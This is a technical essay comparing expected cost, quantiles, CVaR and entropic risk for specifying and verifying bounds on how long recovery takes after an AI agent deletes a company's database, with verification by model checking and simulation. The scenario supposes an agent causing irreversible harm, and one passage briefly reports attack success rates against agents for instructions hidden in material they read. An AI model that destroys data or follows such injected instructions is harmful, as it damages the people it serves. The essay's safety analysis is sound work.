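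Hau and colleagues note that the problem does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost, an approach that Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott developed for CVaR in 2011. These methods fix the reserve w in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and minimise the expected cost beyond it. Let u(s, b) be the lowest expected cost beyond the reserve when b units of it are left. Then u(s, 0) = e(s), u is 0 in recovered states, and with one unit of cost per step

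u(s, b) = min over a of Σ P(s, a, t) · u(t, b − 1),

where the sum runs over all states t. The best CVaR for a worst share of 5% is the smallest value of w + u(corrupted, w)/0.05. For the database, this expression is 220 at w = 0, 201 at w = 1, 34 at w = 14 and 15 at w = 15, where Plan B leaves nothing beyond the reserve.

Researchers have considered this approach inefficient because the accumulated cost may be continuous. But when costs are whole numbers, the tool needs only w + 1 copies of the model. With this approach, the task for each fixed w is an ordinary expected-cost problem, which always has an optimal policy without randomness. This confirms Meggendorfer's conjecture that choosing at random never lowers the best CVaR.

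### When CVaR is infinite or misses a slow branch

CVaR over the worst share t of outcomes is at least E[C] and at most E[C]/t, since those outcomes cannot contribute more than the whole expectation. If the expected cost is at most 12 days, for example, CVaR over the worst 5% is at most 240 days. If the expected cost is infinite, as it is for any plan that might lose the database permanently, CVaR is infinite at every level. CVaR therefore cannot rank such plans, although a quantile can.

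Even when CVaR is finite, it depends heavily on the share of worst cases it averages. With a limit of 200 days, Plan A narrowly fails for the worst 5% and passes for the worst 6%, where its CVaR is 168 days. The right share can't be calculated, because choosing it means judging how much weight rare cases deserve.

CVaR is an average over the worst share of incidents, so it can hide differences within that share. Suppose that under another plan only one incident in 10,000 leads to a rebuild, but the rebuild takes 100,000 days on average. That plan and Plan A both have an expected cost of 11 days, and both have a CVaR of 201 days over the worst 5% and 1,001 over the worst 1%. The specification needs a worst share about as small as the probability of the longer rebuild to distinguish the plans clearly. Over the worst 0.01%, Plan A averages 5,604 days and the other plan 100,001. But a company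 would need records of about 10,000 incidents to expect one case from a share that small.

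## How can a bound on the tail be verified, by calculation or by simulation?

A world model can supply the rare cases that the records lack. A verifier can calculate the distribution of C from the transition probabilities, or draw statistical conclusions from many simulated runs. Calculation gives firmer bounds, but simulation works on models too large for calculation.

### Computing the whole distribution

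Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng, in *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*, extend PRISM with queries about the variance, quantiles and CVaR of a cost. For a Markov chain, their method starts with all the probability on the first state at a cost of zero. At each step, it moves the probability along the transitions and records how likely each combination of state and accumulated cost is. It stops when the runs still under way have a total probability of at most ε, an accuracy the user chooses.

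The method reports the probability of an infinite cost separately. For Plan A with lost cases, that probability is about 0.0001, whereas an expected-cost query returns only infinity.

For the original Plan A, the method stops after 2,303 days if ε is 0.001 and after 6,906 days if ε is 0.00001. At most a share ε of the probability is then assigned to the wrong cost, but the error in days can still be large. The method counts unfinished runs at the cost they have reached, so with ε at 0.001 it underestimates Plan A's mean as 10 days instead of 11, and its CVaR over the worst 5% as 181 days instead of 201. A verifier can correct both errors by adding the expected remaining cost of the unfinished runs, which can be calculated from the linear equations for expected cost.

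In the paper's main example, a robot has to visit two places in turn. An ordinary step costs 1 and an obstacle costs 35. A step through mud always costs 3, while a step over ground littered with nails has a 20% chance of costing 5. The route with the lowest expected cost differs from the route with the lowest CVaR over the worst 30%. This can happen because, if a step over nails otherwise costs 1, it costs 1.8 on average, less than the 3 for mud, but the worst 30% of such steps average 3.67.

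To find such routes, the method stores an approximate distribution for each state of the MDP, where ordinary value iteration stores one number. The user sets the highest cost that the approximation can represent, so a long tail may not fit. The approximation can also understate CVaR within that range. In a model of a drone on a surveillance mission, it gave the policy with the lowest expected time a CVaR of 168.8, but the forward method found 169.6 for the same policy. A verifier should therefore fix the policy and run the forward method on the resulting chain. (Minimising CVaR in this model lowered it only to about 169.1, while the expected time rose from 124 to 135.)

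The forward method took 9 seconds on a chain with 12 million states, but 40 minutes on one with 130,000 states that had a much denser network of transitions and a wider range of costs. Minimising CVaR in the MDPs took from 36 seconds to more than four hours.

### Bounds from the mean and variance

Knowing the variance as well as the mean gives a quick bound on the tail without computing the distribution. The variance comes from the same first-step analysis as the mean. If a step from state s costs c(s) and the rest of the recovery costs C′, then C² = c(s)² + 2 · c(s) · C′ + C′². Write x(s) for the expected cost from s, as before, and x₂(s) for the average of C². Then

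x₂(s) = c(s)² + 2 · c(s) · Σ P(s, t) · x(t) + Σ P(s, t) · x₂(t),

with x₂(s) = 0 in the recovered states. For Plan A, this gives

x₂(rebuilding) = 1 + 2 · 999 + 0.999 · x₂(rebuilding), so x₂(rebuilding) = 1,999,000

x₂(corrupted) = 1 + 2 · 10 + 0.01 · 1,999,000 = 20,011.

Plan A's variance is 20,011 − 11² = 19,890, so its standard deviation is about 141 days, with a mean of 11 days. Plan B's standard deviation is zero. The averages of C³ and higher powers can be calculated in the same way, by solving one more linear system for each power.

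Cantelli's inequality turns the mean μ and standard deviation σ into a tail bound. For any positive a,

P(C ≥ μ + a) ≤ σ² / (σ² + a²).

The table shows how many days each inequality needs to guarantee that Plan A recovers with a given probability:

| Probability | Actual quantile | Markov's inequality | Cantelli's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1,100 | 1,414 |
| 99.9% | 2,303 | 11,000 | 4,469 |
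| 99.99% | 4,604 | 110,000 | 14,100 |

At 99%, the guarantee from the variance is worse than the one from the mean alone, because Plan A's standard deviation is so much larger than its mean. The variance helps most when costs cluster around the mean. *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs* (2020) gives an example program whose cost has a mean of at most 2d + 4, a mean square of at most 4d² + 22d + 28 and a variance of at most 22d + 28, where d is a parameter. As d grows, the upper bound on the probability of a cost of 4d or more approaches 1/2 using the mean, 1/4 using the mean square and 0 using the variance.

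Ji and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality as a first check before a slower one. In their drone model, a version of the inequality that uses the third moment gives a probability of at least 0.68 that a flight uses at most 15 units of energy. This bound is enough to verify a required probability of 0.65 but not one of 0.8, although the drone meets both requirements.

For such cases, they fit a mixture of Erlang distributions to the first few moments, using an optimiser to choose the mixture with as few other assumptions as possible. An Erlang distribution is the distribution of the sum of a fixed number of independent exponential waiting times with the same rate. A large enough mixture can approximate any distribution of positive costs, and the method also works for costs that are not whole numbers.

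In tests on seven models with three moments, however, the largest gap between the fitted and simulated cumulative probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.17. Using more moments and a larger mixture reduced the worst gap to 0.07, in under five seconds. The fitted curve is accurate enough to show the general shape of a distribution, but it is not proof of a tail bound. With an error of 0.05, a plan that appears to meet its deadline 99% of the time may meet it only 94% of the time.

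### Variance penalties and entropic risk

A specification could also limit the variance directly, for example by limiting E[C] + k · Var[C] for some penalty factor k. Plan B has the lower value when k exceeds about 0.0002 per day.

Penalising variance also penalises unusually fast recoveries, so a company can improve its score by delaying them. Suppose a repair takes either 1 day or 21 days, with equal probability. Its mean is 11 days and its variance is 100, so with k at 0.1 the penalised cost is 21. If the company delays every fast repair until day 11, the mean rises to 16 days but the variance falls to 25. The penalised cost drops to 18.5, even though half the customers wait ten days longer and none waits less.

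Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024), in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, describe the same fault for rewards, where the best policy avoids further gains once a run has gone well. One alternative they study is the semi-variance, which counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean. In the example, this removes the incentive to delay when k is 0.1, but the incentive returns when k is 0.2, because delaying raises the mean and brings the slow repairs closer to it.

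Variance penalties are also hard to optimise. In *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) prove that comparing the best penalised value with a threshold is EXPTIME-hard. Finding the policy with the smallest variance among those with the best expectation takes only polynomial time.

Entropic risk is easier to optimise. For a cost, it is

ρ = (1/γ) · ln E[e^(γC)],

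where a larger γ > 0 gives more weight to high costs. According to *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021), it is close to the mean plus a multiple of the variance when the weight on high costs is small enough. In the notation here, that is E[C] + (γ/2) · Var[C].

With the exponential, the best action does not depend on the costs already incurred. Since e^(γ(past + future)) = e^(γ · past) · e^(γ · future), those costs multiply the value of every available action by the same factor. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that under mild conditions a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and that value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming can find it. The idea dates from the 1970s, and *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) credits the first studies to Howard and Matheson and to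 Jaquette.

Entropic risk can be infinite even when the mean and variance are finite. Each day of a rebuild multiplies the probability of still being unfinished by 0.999 and multiplies e^(γC) by e^γ. The average of e^(γC) is therefore finite only if 0.999 · e^γ is below 1, which requires γ to be below about 0.0010005.

| γ, per day | Plan A: entropic risk, in days | Plan B: entropic risk, in days |
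|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12.1 | 15 |
| 0.0005 | 20.9 | 15 |
| 0.00099 | 672 | 15 |
| 0.0011 | infinite | 15 |

For any finite chain that is certain to recover, entropic risk is likewise finite only if γ is below the rate at which the tail shrinks. If the tail is heavy, entropic risk is infinite for every positive γ, even when the mean and variance are finite, as they are for a lognormal cost. It is also infinite if there is any chance of permanent loss.

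When entropic risk is finite, it gives an exponential tail bound. Markov's inequality, applied to e^(γC), yields

P(C ≥ c) ≤ e^(−γ(c − ρ)).

With γ = 0.00099, this limits Plan A's chance of taking 20,000 days or more to about 1 in 200 million, compared with 1 in 20,000 from Cantelli's inequality. The bound is almost uninformative near the average.

Su and colleagues also cover entropic value-at-risk. For the worst share t of outcomes, it is the smallest value of ρ + ln(1/t)/γ over all γ. It is never below CVaR, so a limit on it also limits CVaR, but it can be much higher. For the worst 5% of outcomes under Plan A, it is about 3,340 days, while CVaR is 201 days.

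As with CVaR, the sign matters. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) uses the version for rewards, −(1/γ) · ln E[e^(−γX)], which gives more weight to low values. With γ = 1, this formula gives 1.01 days for Plan A's cost.

### What a simulation can miss

Statistical model checking estimates a property from simulated runs. It does not have to store every state of the model, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states. Budde and colleagues simulate a benchmark with 17 billion states. An MDP needs a fixed policy before it can be simulated.

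A simulation of 100 runs of Plan A, like a record of 100 incidents, has a 37% chance of containing no rebuild. If it contains none, the sample mean is one day and the sample standard deviation is zero. The textbook 95% confidence interval, which is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then contains only one day, although the true mean is 11 days.

Budde and colleagues tested this interval on a similar chain, in which an outcome that occurs in one run in 1,000 accounts for the whole mean. With 500 runs, the interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, which is roughly the chance of seeing the rare outcome at least once. On 44 more ordinary benchmarks, with 1,000 runs per interval, the textbook method's intervals contained the true mean significantly less than 95% of the time in ten cases.

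A common variation keeps simulating until the interval is narrow enough. It did worse, falling significantly short in 16 cases and reaching only 72% in one. For Plan A, this rule would usually stop after the first few runs, because identical results give an interval of width zero.

### Why samples alone cannot bound the mean from above

Better statistics cannot solve this problem. Suppose that 1,000 simulated runs all took 15 days. The model might be Plan B, or it might have a branch that one run in a million enters and that takes a trillion days. A thousand runs would miss this branch 99.9% of the time, yet it adds a million days to the mean. A method valid for both models would therefore have to give an upper bound of at least a million days, even if the model is Plan B. Since the hidden branch could be even longer, no finite bound is safe.

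Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, credit Bahadur and Savage with proving that no method can give a bounded confidence interval for a mean without some restriction on the distribution.

Simulation can still give a lower bound on the mean, because costs are never negative and an unseen branch cannot pull the mean below what the other runs contribute. Budde and colleagues obtain one by setting the largest samples to zero before averaging. These are a small share of all samples, and the share shrinks as the number of runs grows. For Plan A at 95% confidence, the lower bound is typically about 0.96 days after 1,000 runs, 3.1 days after 100,000 and 6.9 days after a million.

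To establish an upper bound, a verifier must know something about the model's structure. If the verifier knows a limit on the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest step cost, the geometric tail of a finite chain limits how much the longest runs can add to the mean. Standard statistical methods for bounded quantities can then estimate what the remaining runs contribute. Budde and colleagues prove that this approach works but is impractical. For a chain with five states, a smallest probability of 0.05 and step costs of at most 1, a verifier would have to follow runs for more than 500 million steps to limit the neglected part of the mean to 1. Estimating the rest to within one unit with the standard inequality for bounded quantities would then take more than 10^17 runs.

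More specific knowledge helps far more. The certificate for Plan A proved that a rebuild takes at most 1,050 days on average. A verifier who has this certificate needs simulation only to estimate how often a rebuild begins, and each run needs to cover only one day. Typically, about 100 of 10,000 runs would lead to a rebuild, which shows with 95% confidence that the true chance is at most 1.18%. The expected recovery time is then at most 1 + 0.0118 · 1,050 = 13.4 days.

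### How many runs does a quantile need?

Samples can bound a quantile from above without any assumption about the tail, because a quantile does not depend on how long the runs beyond it last. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(c) be the true probability that C is at most c, and let F̂(c) be the share of k simulated runs with a cost of at most c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

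Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

for every c at once. The same runs can therefore support statements about every budget and every quantile, with no loss of confidence.

To show that the 99% quantile is at most c, F̂(c) − Δ must be at least 0.99. F̂(c) is at most 1, so Δ must be at most 0.01, which takes 18,445 runs at 95% confidence. For the 99.9% quantile, Δ must be at most 0.001, which takes about 1.84 million runs at the same confidence.

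These are minimum numbers, and with exactly that many runs the upper bound is the longest run. For Plan A's 99% quantile, the longest of 18,445 runs would typically take almost 6,000 days. With 1.84 million runs, the bound falls to about 107 days. However many runs the verifier adds, the bound will hardly ever reach the true quantile of one day, because exactly 99% of recoveries take one day and any allowance for error moves the bound into the slowest 1%. Budde and colleagues give a similar example with two equally likely costs, 1 and 2. The median is 1, but a sound upper bound has to be 2.

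Checking a single requirement takes far fewer runs. If the specification requires a 99.9% chance of recovering within a fixed budget, 2,995 runs without a failure are enough, because a plan with a lower chance would achieve this less than 5% of the time (0.999^2,995 is just under 0.05). Plan B would pass this test with a budget of 15 days. For a 99% chance, 299 runs without a failure are enough. Allowing one failure raises the number needed for 99.9% to about 4,740. The verifier must set the number of runs and the permitted failures in advance, since adding runs until the result looks good would invalidate the 5% limit.

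The longest of 2,995 runs is also a valid upper bound on the 99.9% quantile, with the same confidence, so the 1.84 million runs are needed only for a guarantee that covers the whole distribution at once. A computer can often complete either number of runs, but a team testing the model against real incidents will probably never see 3,000 of them.

### Which tail does a sampled CVaR average?

The 2025 paper also gives confidence intervals for CVaR, with finite upper and lower limits even if the cost is unbounded. It uses the formula for gains, which averages the lowest values, so for a cost it covers the lowest-cost outcomes. The intervals are therefore consistent with the impossibility result for the mean. That result does rule out a finite upper limit for CVaR over the worst outcomes, which is never below the mean.

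One of the paper's benchmarks counts how many draws a collector needs to complete a set of coupons. In 1,000 runs, the mean was 12.90 draws and the reported CVaR at level 0.3 was 8.71, which is the average over the luckiest 30% of runs. The same formula gives one day instead of 201 days for Plan A's recovery time at level 0.05.

No method can compute a finite upper bound on the costly tail from samples alone, because that bound would also be an upper bound on the mean. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that the distribution is not heavy-tailed for its CVaR guarantees, but not for its quantile guarantees. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) also covers heavy tails, but only if higher moments are bounded. Samples cannot confirm either assumption, because both concern unobserved runs.

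Simulation can still show that a plan fails a CVaR limit. If the verifier again sets the same share of the largest samples to zero, a million runs of Plan A are typically enough to prove that its CVaR over the worst 5% is at least 120 days. The verifier can then reject the plan under a limit of 100 days.

To show that a plan passes, the verifier again needs a calculated limit on the slow branch. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a reserve of one day, CVaR over the worst 5% is at most one day plus 20 (1/0.05) times the expected cost beyond the first day. The 10,000 one-day runs and the certificate together limit that expected cost to 0.0118 · 1,050 = 12.4 days. Plan A's CVaR is therefore at most 249 days with 95% confidence, and its true value is 201 days.

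## Which bound should a safety specification for an AI system use?

Of the two database plans, Plan A is better by expected cost and by the 99% quantile, but Plan B is better by CVaR and is the only one that meets a requirement of a 99.5% chance of recovery within 30 days.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan | What it ignores | Plan A if 1 database in 10,000 is lost | Finding the best policy |
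|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 11 days | 15 days | A | How the cost is spread over incidents | Infinite | Polynomial time |
| 99% quantile | 1 day | 15 days | A | How long the slowest 1% take | 1 day | Time grows with the budget; probably no polynomial-time algorithm |
| Chance of recovery within 30 days | 99.03% | 100% | B | How far late recoveries overrun | 99.03% | As for the quantile |
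| CVaR, worst 5% | 201 days | 15 days | B | The other 95%, and differences within the worst 5% | Infinite | Exponential time in the worst case |

The quantile and the 30-day requirement give different results only because they are set at different levels. If the 30-day requirement were set at 99% instead of 99.5%, Plan A would meet it too.

### The case for expected cost

An insurer that covers 10,000 independent incidents should choose Plan A. Recovery will average 11 days per incident, give or take 1.4 (the standard deviation of 141 days divided by the square root of 10,000). The insurer pays for about 110,000 days of recovery, compared with 150,000 under Plan B. The chance that Plan A turns out worse is below 1%. A tail-risk bound that required Plan B would add about 40,000 days of downtime, which is also a harm. An AI agent that makes many small, unrelated mistakes, such as misfiling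 records, is in a similar position.

Expected cost is also the easiest of the four measures to work with, because tools can optimise it quickly and the expected costs of several systems add up exactly. A policy that minimises expected cost stays the best one by that measure as the repair proceeds, whereas a company that minimises CVaR may want to change its plan midway.

If long recoveries are especially harmful, the cost function can give later days more weight. Suppose each day after the 30th counts as 1.5 days. Of Plan A's 11 expected days, 9.7 fall after day 30, so its expected cost rises to 11 + 0.5 · 9.7 = 15.9. Plan B stays at 15 and is now better. The model has to record how many of the first 30 days have passed, but this is still an ordinary expected-cost problem. CVaR gives the same kind of extra weight to days beyond its reserve.

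### Harms that do not average out

The average describes the insurer's costs, but not what its customers experience. About 100 of the 10,000 customers need a rebuild, and the time the others save doesn't help those 100 unless someone compensates them. A company with only one incident faces the same odds as a single customer, which is why Meggendorfer objects to using the expectation for plans that run only once.

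In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. This gives defenders of expected cost a good reply, because the theorem applies even to a single choice. However, it supports averaging a function that reflects how bad each outcome is, and that may be very different from the number of days recovery takes. Someone still has to choose the function, and a limit on its average allows an arbitrarily bad outcome if that outcome is rare enough.

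Correlation is a bigger problem for the insurer. If any two incidents have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 14 days, however many incidents the insurer covers. If a single fault ruins all 10,000 backups together with probability 0.01, the standard deviation is about 99 days. Copies of the same AI agent at many companies could easily share a fault. In both cases the expected cost is still 11 days per incident, so the specification can still use it to compare long-run costs, but the expected cost no longer predicts what the insurer will pay.

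Sample averages also converge slowly when the variance is infinite, and when the tail exponent is 1 or less, the mean itself is not finite. CVaR is then infinite too, so this is a reason to prefer a quantile or a recovery budget, as Ahmad and Dobson concluded for the costs of blackouts.

A very strict limit on the average could control the tail, but Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that it may penalise normal cases too heavily. For the database, Markov's inequality led to a limit of 0.3 days, which rules out even Plan B.

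Work that sets out to avoid averages can also end up relying on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models and leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. But its safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a serious violation has a severity of 1 and a minor one 0.25. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

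Expected cost is therefore a reasonable main limit when harms are small, numerous and nearly independent, and when the party that benefits from the quick recoveries also bears the losses from the slow ones. An AI agent that can delete a company's only database does not meet those conditions.

### What research on AI agents asks for

Few designs for AI agents include recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The survey also warns that rollback can cause new harm. An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may repeat requests it has already made, such as sending a payment a second time.

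Li and colleagues treat recovery as an optimisation problem. The agent starts in a harmful state and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[R(τ)] subject to the final state being safe,

where τ is the whole course of the recovery and R is a score for how well it matches human preferences. People who compared recovery plans named eight qualities that matter, including speed, thoroughness and the avoidance of new harm. In this model each action has exactly one result, so only the agent's own choices are random. It therefore cannot represent Plan A, where the same restore sometimes works and sometimes leads to a rebuild.

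In practice, a language model drafts ten recovery plans and a second model picks one. Li and colleagues tested this on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent has to repair harm on a simulated computer within 15 or 50 steps. Human judges compared pairs of attempts, and their verdicts were converted into chess-style ratings. A selector trained on 1,130 human comparisons raised the agent's rating by 120 points over having no selector, which means judges would prefer the agent with the trained selector about 67% of the time. A selector that followed written criteria raised the rating by 75 points. These ratings measure which recoveries people prefer, not how often recovery fails or how long the slowest recoveries take. People also tended to favour fast, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones, which could lead an agent to choose Plan A.

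In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) ask where an interrupted agent should resume. The newest saved version may have failed a check, while an older one passed. They require the system to choose a starting point that the evidence supports and an action that its rules permit, or else to stop. In 20 paired tests with files, always restoring the newest version led to a forbidden starting point every time, yet all 20 final files passed their checks, so testing only the end result would have missed the error.

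One of the paper's implementations allows at most three recovery attempts. This cap guarantees a limit on the agent's work, but an agent that reaches it may have recovered nothing, and C is then infinite unless someone else finishes the repair. The paper also counts the work repeated after a failure at the eighth step. Starting over took eight extra actions, while resuming from a checkpoint took one.

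Two other papers classify actions by whether an agent can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing |
| R1 | Exact restoration from a saved state |
| R2 | Compensation at a "bounded, knowable cost" |
| R3 | A human, an outside process or "unbounded effort" |
| R4 | Impossible |

Judged by cost alone, deleting the database is an R3 action if Plan A is the only way to recover, because there is no limit on how long a rebuild could take. With Plan B, the cost is bounded and known, as R2 requires. The classification is still uncertain, however. Of 148 tools that one author reviewed with AI assistance, only 75 received the same class as in the draft registry, and 67 received a higher one.

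Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes for agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. They point out that once an agent has taken an action it can compensate for but not undo, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensation. In their experiments, undoing work only back to the first conflicting action wasted an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a full restart, and quality differed little. They report averages and do not bound the tail.

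Pan and colleagues do limit tail risk, but they measure it with a risk score. Their method scores each step of an agent's work using fixed rules and a language model's judgement. It then samples possible results of the next step, averages the worst ones with extra weight on the most severe, and checks whether this average fits within the remaining risk budget. With one Llama model, attacks hidden in material the agent reads succeeded 14% of the time, down from 45.5%.

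Checking one step at a time does not guarantee that the total cost stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 10 over the worst 5% of outcomes, and each of two independent steps costs 15 with probability 2.5%, 5 with probability 2.5%, and otherwise nothing. Each step averages 10 over its worst 5%, so the first passes, and the second passes only if the first cost nothing. If the system takes the second step whenever it passes, the total cost averages 14.75 over its worst 5%.

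None of these papers limits the probability distribution of recovery cost. The R2 class comes closest, since it requires the cost to have a maximum, but it does not limit how large that maximum may be. A specification that limits the distribution has to take its form from model checking.

### A combined specification

No single measure in the comparison covers everything that matters for the database, but a specification can combine several. To keep the expectation and CVaR finite, it needs the penalty D for failure. Let C_D be the cost up to the point where the database is recovered, lost or abandoned, plus D if it is lost or abandoned. With D set at 10,000 days, a policy meets the specification if all four of these conditions hold:

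P≥0.9999 [F recovered]

P≥0.995 [F recovered with days ≤ 30]

CVaR_0.05(C_D) ≤ 60

E[C_D] ≤ 20

The condition on eventual recovery stops the company from giving up on hard cases. The 30-day condition reflects how long the company can survive without its data, and the CVaR condition protects customers who are still waiting after 30 days. The limit on expected cost keeps ordinary recoveries short, because without it a plan that always took 29 days would pass.

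The test below includes a more realistic version of Plan B, which destroys the last copy of the data on its final day in one incident out of 100,000.

| Condition | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B with rare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers eventually: at least 99.99% | 100% | 100% | 99.999% |
| Recovers within 30 days: at least 99.5% | 99.03%, fails | 100% | 99.999% |
| CVaR, worst 5%: at most 60 days | 201, fails | 15 | 17 |
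| Expected cost: at most 20 days | 11 | 15 | 15.1 |

Both versions of Plan B pass, but Plan A fails two conditions. Without the penalty D, the version of Plan B with rare loss would also fail, as would almost any real procedure.

The limits have to be compatible with each other. If the specification capped the expected cost at 12 days, no policy could meet all the limits. The company would have to use Plan A in at least 75% of incidents to bring the average down to 12 days, but the 30-day condition allows Plan A in at most 51% of incidents and the CVaR condition in at most 23%.

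A company can therefore meet all four conditions by drawing lots and using Plan A in 22% of incidents, even though the customers assigned to Plan A still face a 1% chance of a rebuild. If the specification is meant to protect each customer, it should require every plan the lottery can select to meet the conditions.

Checking a fixed plan is straightforward because all four figures come from the same distribution, but finding a policy that meets all the conditions is harder. Křetínský and Meggendorfer studied combinations of CVaR, expectation and quantile limits for final outcomes and long-run averages, but not for accumulated costs. For recovery costs, Meggendorfer's linear program covers CVaR and expected cost together. The 30-day condition adds one more linear inequality, as long as the program tracks at least the first 30 days.

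### Who sets the levels

A small change in level can reverse the choice of plan, so it matters who sets the levels. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They suggest that society could set a risk curve, which gives the acceptable yearly frequency of events of each size.

A risk curve shows why a round percentage is a poor starting point. If a sector has 1,000 database incidents a year, a 99.5% chance of recovery within 30 days allows five overruns a year on average. If AI agents become more common and incidents rise to 100,000 a year, the same percentage allows 500. Keeping the average at five would require a 99.995% chance. Regulators already set limits of this kind in other fields. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

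The right level also depends on the use. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) favours focusing on the worst outcomes for medical or legal advice, and using a measure closer to the average for casual conversation. Its method lets an operator adjust the level after training. This is useful for a chatbot but risky for a recovery bound, because an operator who prefers Plan A could lower the requirement until Plan A passes. The specification should therefore fix its levels before anyone compares the plans.

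Surveys are unlikely to settle the matter. In a study by Li and colleagues, when two people rated the same pair of recovery plans, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. A public body can still choose a level, but it has to defend the choice as a judgement about whose losses matter.

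### The least certain probabilities

A serious objection to tail-risk bounds is that they depend on the rarest events in the model, for which there is the least data. If those probabilities are wrong, a precise CVaR gives false confidence. The objection is correct, but it applies to expected cost almost as much:

| Model of Plan A | Expected cost | 99% quantile | Recovery within 30 days | CVaR, worst 5% |
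|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 1 | 99.03% | 201 |
| Rebuilds take twice as long | 21 | 1 | 99.01% | 401 |
| The restore fails twice as often | 21 | 694 | 98.06% | 401 |

Either error roughly doubles both the expected cost and CVaR, because about 10 of the 11 days come from rebuilds. A company that switched from CVaR to expected cost would still rely on the same doubtful probabilities. The chance of recovery within 30 days hardly depends on the length of a rebuild, so it is the more reliable figure here, although it doesn't measure what happens after 30 days.

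Dalrymple and colleagues answer a broader version of the objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately, by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is less convincing for recovery, because an agent can delete a database without planning well, and its ability to plan is not evidence of how often a backup fails.

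The better response is to prefer plans and bounds that depend on things a team can test. Plan B's 15-day limit depends only on the procedure working as described, which a team can check by rehearsing it, and not on any rare probability. For a plan that relies on a backup, 598 successful nightly test restores in a row, or about 20 months of testing, would show with 95% confidence that the restore works at least 99.5% of the time, provided that the tests are independent and resemble a real incident. Measuring rebuild times would take far longer, because rebuilds are so rare and slow.
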